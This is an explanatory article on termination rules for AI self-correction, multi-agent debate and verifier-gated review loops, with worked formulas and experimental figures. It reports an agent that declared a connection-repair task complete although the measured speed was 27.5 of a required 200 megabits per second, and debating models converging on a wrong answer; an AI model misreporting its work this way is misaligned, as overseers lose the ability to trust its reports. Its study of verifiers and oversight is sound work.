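# When to Stop: Termination Rules for AI Self-Correction, Debate and Review Loops

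## How review loops work and what can stop them

In a review loop, an AI model drafts an answer, something checks or criticises the draft, and the model tries again. Developers build these loops around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a model's first attempt is often not the best it can produce. The loop has no natural end, since a critic asked for faults can usually supply another. Its designer therefore has to choose a stopping rule, which determines when the loop ends and which draft it returns.

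The generator is the model that writes and revises the answer. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects the answer, such as a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a person. A judge is a verifier that is a model. A round is one criticism or check followed by one revision. In a debate, a round is one exchange of arguments.

### Critique and revision

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple form of this loop, in which one language model does every job under three different prompts. Given a task, the model writes a first draft, y₀. It then receives the task and the draft, with an instruction to give feedback. Examples in the prompt steer it towards specific remarks that it can act on. In one sample, the model criticises a program for adding up the numbers from 1 to N by brute force and recommends the formula n(n+1)/2.

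The algorithm then runs a stop test, written as stop(fb, t). If the test passes, the loop ends. Otherwise, the model writes a new draft from the task and the whole history of drafts and feedback, and the cycle repeats. The test's only inputs are fb, the feedback just written, and t, the number of iterations so far. The program can extract a signal such as a numerical score from fb, and it can end the loop when t reaches a preset count. Nothing from outside the model shows whether the answer is right, so researchers call this kind of revision intrinsic self-correction.

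In the experiments the loop ran until the output met the criterion for the task, up to a maximum of four iterations. Dialogue had a cap of three. Code readability had five, a number that the authors put down to their budget. The scores by round, averaged over GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, were these:

| Task | First draft | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
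| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Constrained generation | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

Constrained generation means writing a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given concepts, and a first draft easily leaves some out. The first round produced 11.3 of the 20.7 points gained on this task, and 5.0 of the 6.8 points gained in code optimisation.

These numbers describe models several generations old, but newer models show the same flattening curve. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) ran three newer models for ten iterations on 50 programming tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four iterations, while the cost kept growing roughly linearly. The comparison is loose, because their feedback came from running the code and Self-Refine's came from the model reading its own output.

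Critique and revision can also produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took a model trained for helpfulness and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model criticised each reply against a written principle, picked at random from a set of 16, then rewrote the reply. Each of the 182,831 prompts got a fixed four critique-and-revision pairs, with no test of whether a reply needed another pass.

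The researchers scored the revisions with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, as did scores for helpfulness and harmlessness combined, but scores for helpfulness alone fell. The best place to stop therefore depended on which score one cared about. When Bai and colleagues read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later gains were less obvious. They cautioned that preference-model scores become less calibrated at high values, so the measured benefit of the last revisions is the least certain part of the result.

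### Debate among models

Two different procedures are called debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one meant to produce better answers. Several copies of a model answer a question independently, then each reads the others' answers and updates its own. In one example, two copies had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, which makes 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One copy first answered 225 and the other 595. The first copy changed its answer to 560 after one exchange and to 595 after another. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies for two rounds to limit computation. They note that the copies usually reached agreement, although nothing guarantees it.

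Debate for oversight is instead meant to help a person supervise systems more capable than they are. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two agents state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents defend their answers and do not revise them.

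Irving and colleagues argue that a debate should not end just because the judge feels sure, and they illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge may feel certain until Alice points out that the passport will not arrive in time. Alaska then looks right until Bob mentions an expedited service that takes two weeks. The judge could have been confident but wrong at each step. In their account, the debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Experiments generally use a simpler stopping rule. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater exactly three turns of at most 100 words.

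### Agents under review

An agent is a model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files or queries a database, reads the result and chooses its next action. The cycle repeats until someone or something decides that the task is done. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed agent frameworks, the software that runs these cycles, and found that many let the model's own signals help decide when to stop. In one of the paper's recorded runs, an agent was repairing a simulated customer's internet connection. The task required at least 200 megabits per second and the measured speed was 27.5, but the agent declared the task complete and the program stopped.

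A reviewed agent cannot end its run this way, because it must first pass a completion gate, a check outside the agent that determines whether the work counts as finished. If the check fails, the agent keeps working, ideally after being told why it failed. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a gate that requires evidence for the agent's claim that it has finished. Some coding tools now offer goal commands that keep an agent working until a check finds that the stated goal has been met.

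*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists five ways an agent loop can end: a verifier confirms that the goal has been met, the loop reaches its step limit (typically 20 to 50), the money or time runs out, the last few steps change nothing, or an error makes further work pointless. Only the first counts as success, so a program that records only that the loop ended does not show whether it succeeded.

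### What each rule observes

A *fixed budget* is a limit on rounds, tokens (the units of text a model processes), time or money, set before the run. The loop stops when it reaches the limit, regardless of the answer, so an easy question gets the same budget as a hard one. It is nevertheless the most common rule in research on self-refinement, according to Hammar and colleagues. Most loops with a more elaborate rule also keep a budget as a backup, because a loop without an effective bound can go on calling models and tools forever, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes.

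A *convergence test* compares successive drafts, or the positions of several debaters, and stops the loop when they no longer change. A simple version, which *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests for writing tools, counts edits and tracks the length of the text. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compares meaning instead. A small model turns each draft into a vector of 384 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two drafts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. In the paper's worked example, the loop stops once that distance has stayed below 0.06 for two consecutive revisions. All of these tests detect stability, so they can stop a loop on a wrong answer that no longer changes. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that models in a debate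 can persuade one another to agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

A *confidence threshold* stops the loop when the estimated probability of being right passes a set level. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a similar rule based on Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each round, a judge scores the debaters' agreement with a number s between 0 and 1. The program then adds log[f₁(s)/f₀(s)] to a running total, where f₁ is the distribution of scores in debates that have converged and f₀ is the distribution in debates that have not. With a permitted error rate of 5% in each direction, the debate ends when the total rises above log(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, or falls below −2.94. In Morandi's example, a first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing and leads to another round. The total measures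 evidence that the debaters have converged. How well it also indicates that their answer is correct depends on how closely the judge's scores tracked correctness in the debates used for calibration.

*Judge satisfaction* ends the loop when a judge approves the answer or scores it above a set level. Self-Refine's stop score is an example, although the same model generates and judges the answer. Shrivastava's loop has a separate critic and stops if the critic's reply begins with "APPROVED". Because this rule relies on an opinion about the answer, it is only as good as that opinion.

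An *outside check* relies on something other than a model's judgment, such as whether a program passes its tests. It is reliable only for what it covers, so designers often pair it with a judge. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a model translates mathematics into a formal language. A proof checker tests whether the result is well formed, and a judge assesses four other criteria. The loop accepts an output only if it passes on all counts. It allows at most five refinement steps and stops early after three without progress.

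### Which draft comes back

A loop must choose which draft to return as well as when to stop. Shrivastava traces a loop that was asked whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The first four drafts received quality scores of 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62. The last two revisions hardly changed the meaning, so the convergence test ended the loop and the program returned the fourth draft, although the third had scored higher.

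Self-Refine's main algorithm returns the last draft. For inventing acronyms, where a change that helps pronunciation may hurt something else, it returns the highest-scoring draft instead. In one case, four successive acronyms scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, so a loop stopped after the third would return the 12 if it kept the last draft and the 17 if it kept the best. For dialogue, Madaan and colleagues chose the highest-scoring reply but excluded the first draft, so the loop could not return it even if every revision was worse.

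Hammar and colleagues keep the best program found so far, so a bad revision wastes only the money spent on it. They score each program by running it. When a model scores its own drafts, as in Self-Refine, "best so far" means the draft the model rated highest.

### Stopping too early and too late

A loop stops too early if it ends before the answer is right or the work is complete, as with the 27.5-megabit connection, and too late if it continues after the work is done. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies failures in agent runs, calls the first premature termination and the second termination miss. Stopping late wastes money and gives the model more chances to spoil a good answer.

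Five more terms describe what can happen before a loop stops. The examples use the treasure chest, whose correct total is 595. Only the recovery happened in the actual debate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False accept | A verifier approves a wrong or unfinished answer | The judge approves 560 |
| False reject | A verifier refuses a right and finished answer | The judge sends 595 back for revision |
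| Recovery | A revision turns a wrong answer into a right one | 560 becomes 595 |
| Harmful flip | A revision turns a right answer into a wrong one | 595 becomes 225 |
| Oracle stopping | An experimenter uses the known correct answer to decide when the loop ends | The experimenter halts the loop at the first draft that gives 595 |

A false accept ends the loop too early, while a false reject prolongs it and risks turning a right answer into a wrong one. Over a set of questions, accuracy after revision equals accuracy before it, plus the share of answers that change from wrong to right (recoveries), minus the share that change from right to wrong (harmful flips). Revision therefore lowers accuracy when harmful flips outnumber recoveries, as has happened in experiments on self-correction.

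Self-Refine's results on school mathematics show how much false accepts can matter. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, but only 74.8% of its answers were right before refinement. If both figures describe the same drafts, the model approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. So refinement did almost nothing, with ChatGPT's accuracy rising to 75.0% and GPT-3.5's staying at 64.1%.

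Madaan and colleagues then repeated the test with oracle stopping, sending an answer back for revision only if the answer key showed it was wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy reached 68.9%. Because the model never revised a correct answer, accuracy could only rise or stay level. The extra 4.8 points measure what the loop could gain from a perfect verifier, which users seldom have unless they already know the answer.

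## Theory of when another round is worth running

### The break-even condition

Suppose a model answers a share a of its questions correctly. One round of revision spoils a fraction h of the right answers (the harmful-flip rate) and repairs a fraction b of the wrong ones (the recovery rate). Across all the questions, the round gains (1 − a)b and loses ah, so accuracy changes by

(1 − a)b − ah

This is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones before the round. A more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, so with the same b and h it gains less or loses more.

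| Accuracy before the round | Ratio b/h needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, state the condition in this form for yes-or-no decisions, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right. When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can replace one wrong answer with another, so b must count only the changes that end on the right answer.

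When accuracy is already high, the condition can become impossible to meet. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% accuracy, no recovery rate can make up for a harmful-flip rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. Repairing every wrong answer would add only five percentage points.

Reitich's experiments show how much the starting accuracy matters. The language model Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems on its own, so another round would raise its accuracy only if it repaired wrong answers at more than about 5.2 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. When it solved the problems again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral, in its prompt, it repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. The ratio of the two rates was only about 1.5, and accuracy fell to 67.4%. Mistral started at 34.6%, where a ratio of about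 0.53 is enough. With Llama's solutions in its prompt, it repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers, spoiled 10 of 173 right ones and reached 85.2%. Mistral's rates were much better than Llama's, but even with Llama's rates it would have gained about 16 points, roughly as many as Llama lost, because it started lower.

The change in accuracy over a round gives only the difference between recoveries and harmful flips. Reitich illustrates this with a published test in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. The model may have changed eight right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or changed 17 and corrected all nine of its errors. An experimenter has to record whether each answer was right before and after the round to separate the two rates.

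The condition also gives equal weight to spoiling a correct answer and repairing a wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more general formula, with a weight λ on harm and a penalty for the extra computation. A round that revises every answer is then worth running if (1 − a)b − λah exceeds the penalty. If spoiling an answer is twice as bad as repairing one is good, the ratio of b to h needed at 90% accuracy rises from 9 to 18, even with no penalty for computation. Zhang's experiments weight harm and repair equally and leave out the penalty.

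### Repeating the round

If b and h stay the same from round to round, the accuracy after the next round is

a_next = (1 − h)a + b(1 − a)

Another round raises accuracy when (1 − a)b > ah, which rearranges to a < b/(b + h). Accuracy stops changing at the break-even point, a = b/(b + h), and above that point another round lowers accuracy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, turn this recurrence into a formula for the accuracy after t rounds:

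Acc_t = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

Acc₀ is the starting accuracy and Upp is the limit. The paper's formula uses a "confidence level", the chance that a right answer survives revision, and a "critique score", the chance that revision repairs a wrong one. These are 1 − h and b, so Upp = b/(b + h) and α = 1 − b − h. Subtracting Upp from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the gap between the accuracy and its limit by α, which gives the formula.

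If each round spoils 5% of right answers (h = 0.05) and repairs 20% of wrong ones (b = 0.20), accuracy approaches 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. In the first round, a model that starts at 60% gains 8 points from repairs and loses 3 from spoiled answers, ending at 65%. A model that starts at 90% gains 2 points and loses 4.5, ending at 87.5%.

| Rounds | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% |
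|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% |

Upp stands for "upper bound", but it is an upper bound only for a model that starts below it. The model that starts at 90% is already above Upp, so Upp is a lower bound for that model.

With constant rates and b + h below 1, accuracy either rises every round or falls every round. If accuracy is all that matters, the best number of rounds is therefore zero or as many as possible. Suppose instead that a round must add at least two percentage points to justify the resources it uses. The model that starts at 60% should then stop after four rounds, which add 5.0, 3.8, 2.8 and 2.1 points, because a fifth would add only 1.6.

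Yang and colleagues tested the formula by measuring the rates in a single round and using them to predict accuracy over five. They tested eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, and the predicted curves were close to the measured ones. They also set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B at six levels from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. The prompt can change that value. When they asked the model "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the value was below the starting accuracy, so accuracy fell with every round.

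Oracle stopping makes h zero, so the accuracy limit becomes 100% for any recovery rate above zero. With a recovery rate of b = 0.20, the model that starts at 60% would reach 68% after one round and 74.4% after two, and would eventually pass the ordinary loop's limit of 80%. Gains measured with an oracle are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy the same loop would reach in use.

### When the rates change

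Yang and colleagues argue that the round number should not matter, because the model sees only the question and its latest answer. That holds for a single question, but the rates for a whole set of questions are averages, which can drift even if nothing changes on any individual question. For example, a model might start with 100 wrong answers, with a 40% chance of repairing each of 50 in any round and no chance of repairing the rest. Ignoring harmful flips, it would repair 20 of the 100 in the first round, 12 of the remaining 80 (15%) in the second, and about 7 of the remaining 68 (11%) in the third. The rate falls because repairable errors make up a smaller share of those left after each round.

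Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, measured a much steeper fall. When they ran a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on GSM8K, its recovery rate dropped from about 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth. Based on the model's first-round rates, the formula of Yang and colleagues predicts that accuracy would rise from 74% to about 94% in five rounds, but it reached only 87.5%. The formula correctly predicted an improvement but overestimated its size by about half.

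Stronger models may run out of easily corrected errors sooner. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that they make fewer but "deeper" errors, in how they set up a problem or reason about it, and that these are harder to correct than arithmetic mistakes. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5's correction rate was still improving in the third round of reflection, when it reached 68%, while DeepSeek's levelled off at 20% after the first. This hypothesis is based on a handful of models. If it holds, a strong model has both a higher break-even ratio and a lower recovery rate.

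The rates also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich estimated them on a set of arithmetic problems that spanned five levels of nesting, then used them to predict accuracy on new problems. The average error was 0.8 points when the new problems had the same mix of levels, but 7.1 points when they all came from one level. Estimating separate rates for each level cut the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points.

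A change to the prompt can matter as much as a change of questions. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs, all of which had passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when the prompt also included material written by Mistral. A developer using the break-even condition therefore has to measure b and h for their own model, prompt and task, and again when any of these changes.

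A developer also can't safely combine rates from different steps. In another of Reitich's tests, Mistral revised its answer with Llama's help, then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked and corrected the result. Combining the rates of the two steps gave predictions of final accuracy that were off by as much as 12 points for some kinds of problem. Using separate rates for each kind reduced the largest error to about 6 points. Two answers that are both wrong after the first step can differ in how easily the second step can fix them, and a single right-or-wrong label doesn't capture that difference.

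### Comparing the next gain with its cost

Hammar and colleagues treat the loop as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches a random process and chooses when to end it. Each draft has a score x between 0 and 1. In their application, a program scores 0 if it fails its tests, and otherwise scores higher the less time and memory it uses. The loop can run for at most N rounds, and each round carries a penalty c. Stopping at score x gives a reward g(x) = wx, where w is the value of a perfect program. The aim is to maximise the expected reward minus the total penalty for the rounds.

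Let V_k(x) be the most the loop can expect to earn from round k onwards if its current score is x. It satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard tool for decisions made in stages:

V_k(x) = max{ g(x), −c + E[V_{k+1}(x′)] }

Here x′ is the uncertain score after the next round, and E is the average over its possible values. The first term in the braces is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of paying for another round and then acting as well as possible. The loop must stop after the last permitted round, so V_N(x) = g(x), and working backwards from there gives the earlier values.

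In principle, the solution could require a different set of stopping scores for each round. Hammar and colleagues prove that one threshold is enough if a better current score never leads to a worse next score and the expected improvement does not grow as the score rises.

The proof works backwards from the last round. Under these conditions, the advantage of continuing over stopping never grows as the score rises. If it is right to stop at 0.7, it is also right to stop at 0.8, so each round has a threshold score for stopping. Having fewer rounds left never makes continuing more valuable, so the threshold never rises from one round to the next.

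The threshold cannot fall from one round to the next either. Suppose a loop's score already meets the next round's threshold. The score never goes down, so if the loop continues now, it will stop after exactly one more round. That round has the same cost and the same expected gain whenever the loop runs it. If it would not be worth running later, it is not worth running now, so the two thresholds must be equal.

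The rule then amounts to a comparison between one round's expected gain and its cost. Continue if

w × E[x′ − x] > c

and stop otherwise. Looking only one round ahead is often a mistake, because a round that does not pay for itself can still open the way to one that does. Here the expected gains only shrink, so once the next round is not worth its price, no later round will be. With Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, for instance, a round cost about one cent. If a perfect program is worth a dollar, another round pays as long as it should raise the score by more than 0.01. If a perfect program is worth ten cents, the round has to add more than 0.1.

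Hammar and colleagues estimated improvement curves from their ten-round runs of three models, then tested the resulting thresholds on 50 new coding tasks with the same limit on rounds. For four values of w, they compared each threshold with fixed budgets of one to six rounds and with an earlier adaptive rule that picks a threshold from a short list. The optimised threshold gave the highest net payoff in all twelve combinations of model and w. The best fixed budget was larger when quality was worth more, so no single number of rounds suited every case.

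This result covers only one of the two reasons to stop. Because the loop keeps its best draft, the model excludes degradation, so h is zero in the break-even condition. The expected gain can never be negative, and cost is the only reason to stop before the last round. Keeping the best draft suits a task where the program can run and measure each draft, but it offers no protection when the score is wrong. The proof also treats its two conditions as exact, although the researchers inferred them from curves fitted to their data.

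### When the verifier and the reviser both make mistakes

Wu and colleagues study loops that cannot measure each draft reliably. Their rule, VRR-Stop (for "verify-repair-repeat"), uses four error rates: the verifier's false-accept and false-reject rates, and the reviser's b and h.

The program keeps an estimate p of the probability that the current draft is right. One more revision changes this probability by an expected

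(1 − p)b − ph

which is the break-even formula with p in place of a. The loop revises while the estimated gain is positive and stops when it reaches zero or turns negative, which happens when p reaches b/(b + h). With h = 0.05 and b = 0.20, it stops once the draft is at least 80% likely to be right. The condition now applies to one answer at a time, so the loop can revise a doubtful answer and leave a probable one alone.

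The estimate p comes from the verifier's votes, of which there were eight per draft in the experiments. Suppose the verifier approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the draft is right by 0.8/0.3, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. If a draft began with a 60% chance of being right, five approvals and three rejections raise that chance to 83%, so the loop in the example would stop. Four approvals and four rejections lower it to 34%, so the loop would revise the draft. The calculation assumes that the eight votes are independent given whether the draft is right, but repeated judgments by one model may not be.

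The 80% threshold depends only on the reviser, not on the verifier's error rates. Those error rates determine how accurately the program can classify a draft as above or below the threshold.

The rule requires estimates of all four rates. Wu and colleagues estimated b and h from at most 300 pairs of drafts, before and after revision, which they had marked as right or wrong. For the verifier's rates, they fitted a statistical model to votes on unmarked drafts, splitting the drafts into two groups with different approval rates. Even if the estimates are inaccurate, the rule makes the right choice whenever they give the expected gain the correct sign.

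The main result comes from a stress test on 500 GSM8K problems, again with Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers altered numbers or conditions in the reviser's copy of each problem, while the verifier and the final marking used the original. In one case, the model correctly calculated a charge of $75 for 150 minutes billed every ten minutes, but the answer received only four approving votes out of eight. The reviser's copy said seventeen minutes instead of ten, so the reviser changed the answer to $40, which received six approving votes.

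| Stopping rule | Final answers right | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when most votes approve | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least seven of eight votes approve | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always run five rounds | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop finished 60.6 points ahead of five fixed rounds, and nearly all of that margin came from avoiding harmful revisions. In this test, a revision made 79% of right answers wrong and corrected 32% of wrong ones. VRR-Stop's lead over no revision was only 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8). Stopping when most votes approved, which needs no estimates of the four rates, came within 3.2 points of VRR-Stop.

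The same rule scored 69.4%, less than VRR-Stop, when it used the true rates instead of the estimates. Comparing only the next round with stopping is therefore not always the best policy in this setting, and errors in the estimates happened to help. The proof for coding tasks does not apply because it relied on a score that never falls.

VRR-Stop also depends on rates measured in the first round, which cannot reflect later changes. Wu and colleagues built a test in which they cut the first drafts short and corrupted the reviser's copy of the problem from round three onward. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds, then fell to 12% by the sixth. VRR-Stop finished at 69%, well above 12% but far below the 87% that stopping after round two would have given.

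The worst failure came when the verifier could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3 8B, checking its own work, approved 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. VRR-Stop ended with 22.3% of answers right, down from 80.3% in the first drafts. The fitted model estimated that the verifier rejected 8% of right answers, when the true figure was 61%. Suppose a draft has an 80% chance of being right and receives three approvals and five rejections. The chance stays at 80% under the true rates but drops below 1% under the fitted rate, so the program sends the draft to a reviser that turns 94% of right answers into wrong ones.

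More data did not improve the estimate, which was 27% with 120 samples and moved further from the truth with 300. The two groups of drafts had almost the same approval rate, so the fit could not separate them. Large errors do not always do this much harm. For Mistral 7B, the estimated rate at which the verifier approves wrong answers was off by 66 points, yet VRR-Stop finished within 0.3 points of the version that used the true rates. The expected gain was far enough from zero that the error seldom changed the decision.

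For verifiers that discriminate poorly, Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Guard, a fallback that needs no estimates of the error rates. It starts with the first draft and switches to a later one only if that draft receives at least five more approvals, out of eight, than the current draft.

| Model and setting | No revision | Five rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, problem intact | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
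| Qwen2.5-3B, reviser's copy altered | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, reviser's copy altered | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

VRR-Guard avoids the collapse with Llama, but it gives up half the gain from revision when the reviser works properly. The researchers chose the five-vote margin by replaying the same runs on which they report its results, so its performance may be less consistent on new tasks. They also sorted the settings by verifier quality after the fact. Before choosing between the two rules, a deployed system would need labeled examples to test whether its verifier can tell right answers from wrong ones.

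## Theory of repeated checks and their error rates

A verifier's error rate on a single check understates the risk in a loop, because each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Suppose a check has a 5% false-accept rate and the generator makes ten independent wrong attempts. The check catches all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% or so of cases, at least one wrong answer passes, and a loop that stops at the first pass will return a wrong answer.

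### Trying until something passes

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the generator as well as the check. Suppose 2% of attempts are right, right attempts always pass, and 5% of wrong ones pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 20 right ones pass along with 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, d the chance that a right attempt passes and f the chance that a wrong one passes. An attempt then passes with probability s = pd + (1 − p)f. A loop allowed N independent attempts returns a right answer with probability

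(pd/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are right, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore cannot raise the product above the first factor, which is 29% in the example.

| Attempts allowed | Loop returns a right answer | Loop returns a wrong answer | Nothing passes | Right answer with a perfect verifier |
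|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 93.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 14.8% | 36.3% | 48.9% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 28.2% | 69.0% | 2.8% | 63.6% |
| 200 | 29.0% | 71.0% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

With few attempts, a loop with a weak check finds right answers almost as often as one with a perfect verifier. The difference grows with more attempts, so a short trial can make the weak check look adequate.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated the ceiling with two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check which passing programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

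A larger share of weaker models' passing programs were wrong. In many cases, a strong model's first attempt was more likely to be right than a weak model's passing program, so the weak model could not match the strong model's accuracy however many attempts it made.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized false accepts. If a wrong program loses four times what a right one gains, returning a program is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. At that ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. The limit is low because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, which leaves mostly hard ones. A program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong, so a late acceptance deserves less trust than an early one.

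Iyengar later measured a different rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. Across 17 models on HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If the strong model were right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs would be wrong, against 12% of the weak model's. But a false-accept rate measured with one generator may be far below the rate for a better one, because the better generator's mistakes are rarer but harder to catch.

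### Requiring several passes

One remedy is to require every answer to pass the check more than once. If the checks' errors are independent, a wrong answer passes three checks with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. In the example, requiring three passes reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 71% to about 0.6%.

According to *Odds Law* (2026), each independent pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by d/f, which here is 1/0.05, or 20. The odds start at 2 to 98. One pass raises them to 40 to 98, a 29% chance of being right, and three passes raise them to 16,000 to 98, a 99.4% chance.

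The stricter rule needs more attempts, about 50 on average instead of 14 or 15, because it rejects nearly all the wrong answers that used to end the loop. Running all three checks on every attempt would take about 149 checks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) points out that a program can stop checking an attempt at its first rejection without changing which answers it accepts. In the example, this cuts the total to about 54 checks. Stopping early doesn't reduce false rejects, though. If right answers pass each check only 80% of the time, they pass all three 51% of the time, and the loop needs nearly twice as many attempts.

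Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, used a rule of this kind on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model writes a proof and tries once to improve it. The same model is then given a different prompt to check the proof step by step and list critical errors and gaps in its justification. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the list, the model revises the proof, and the check runs again. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes five checks in a row, and rejects it if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up. The loop produced complete proofs for five of the six problems in the 2025 contest.

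Huang and Yang argue that if the verifier misses a critical error, a few more runs will very probably catch it. They base this on experience with the verifier and report no measured error rates, so their results do not show how much the five-pass rule contributed.

False rejects can do more damage in this loop than in one that draws fresh attempts. If a correct proof passes each check 90% of the time, it passes five in a row only 59% of the time. Otherwise, the model revises a correct proof and may introduce an error. Huang and Yang reduce this risk by encouraging the model to make the proof clearer when it disagrees with a complaint.

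*VeriMath* (2026), a system for writing mathematics exam questions, requires three consecutive passes before it accepts a question. A failure triggers a repair and resets the count to zero, since the earlier passes applied to a different version of the question. If the system reaches its repair limit first, it discards the question.

Even one check can do more harm than good when there is no second attempt. Iyengar examined coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a language model judging their proposed fixes. Given one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems with no check and 25.1% when the program submitted only fixes that the judge rated at least 50% likely to be right. The judge had rejected some correct fixes, and the agent had no chance to replace them.

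### Mistakes that checks share

The 0.6% figure depends on the three checks making independent mistakes. Repeated calls to one judge are unlikely to be independent, because whatever misled the judge the first time is still in the answer. Suppose the judge accepts one wrong answer in 40 every time, and accepts the rest often enough to keep the average false-accept rate at 5%. After one pass, 71% of accepted answers are wrong, as before. After three passes, 55% are wrong, and further passes barely change that share. VRR-Stop's eight votes are also unlikely to be independent.

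*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models the less extreme case in which some wrong answers are more likely than others to pass the verifier. In one example, half the answers are right and always pass, while wrong answers pass 30% of the time on average. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Passes required | Accepted answers that are wrong, independent mistakes | Accepted answers that are wrong, shared mistakes |
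|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first check removes 70% of the wrong answers, mostly the ones that are easy to catch. The rest are harder, so the second check removes only 49% of them. The fifth removes 26% of those still left.

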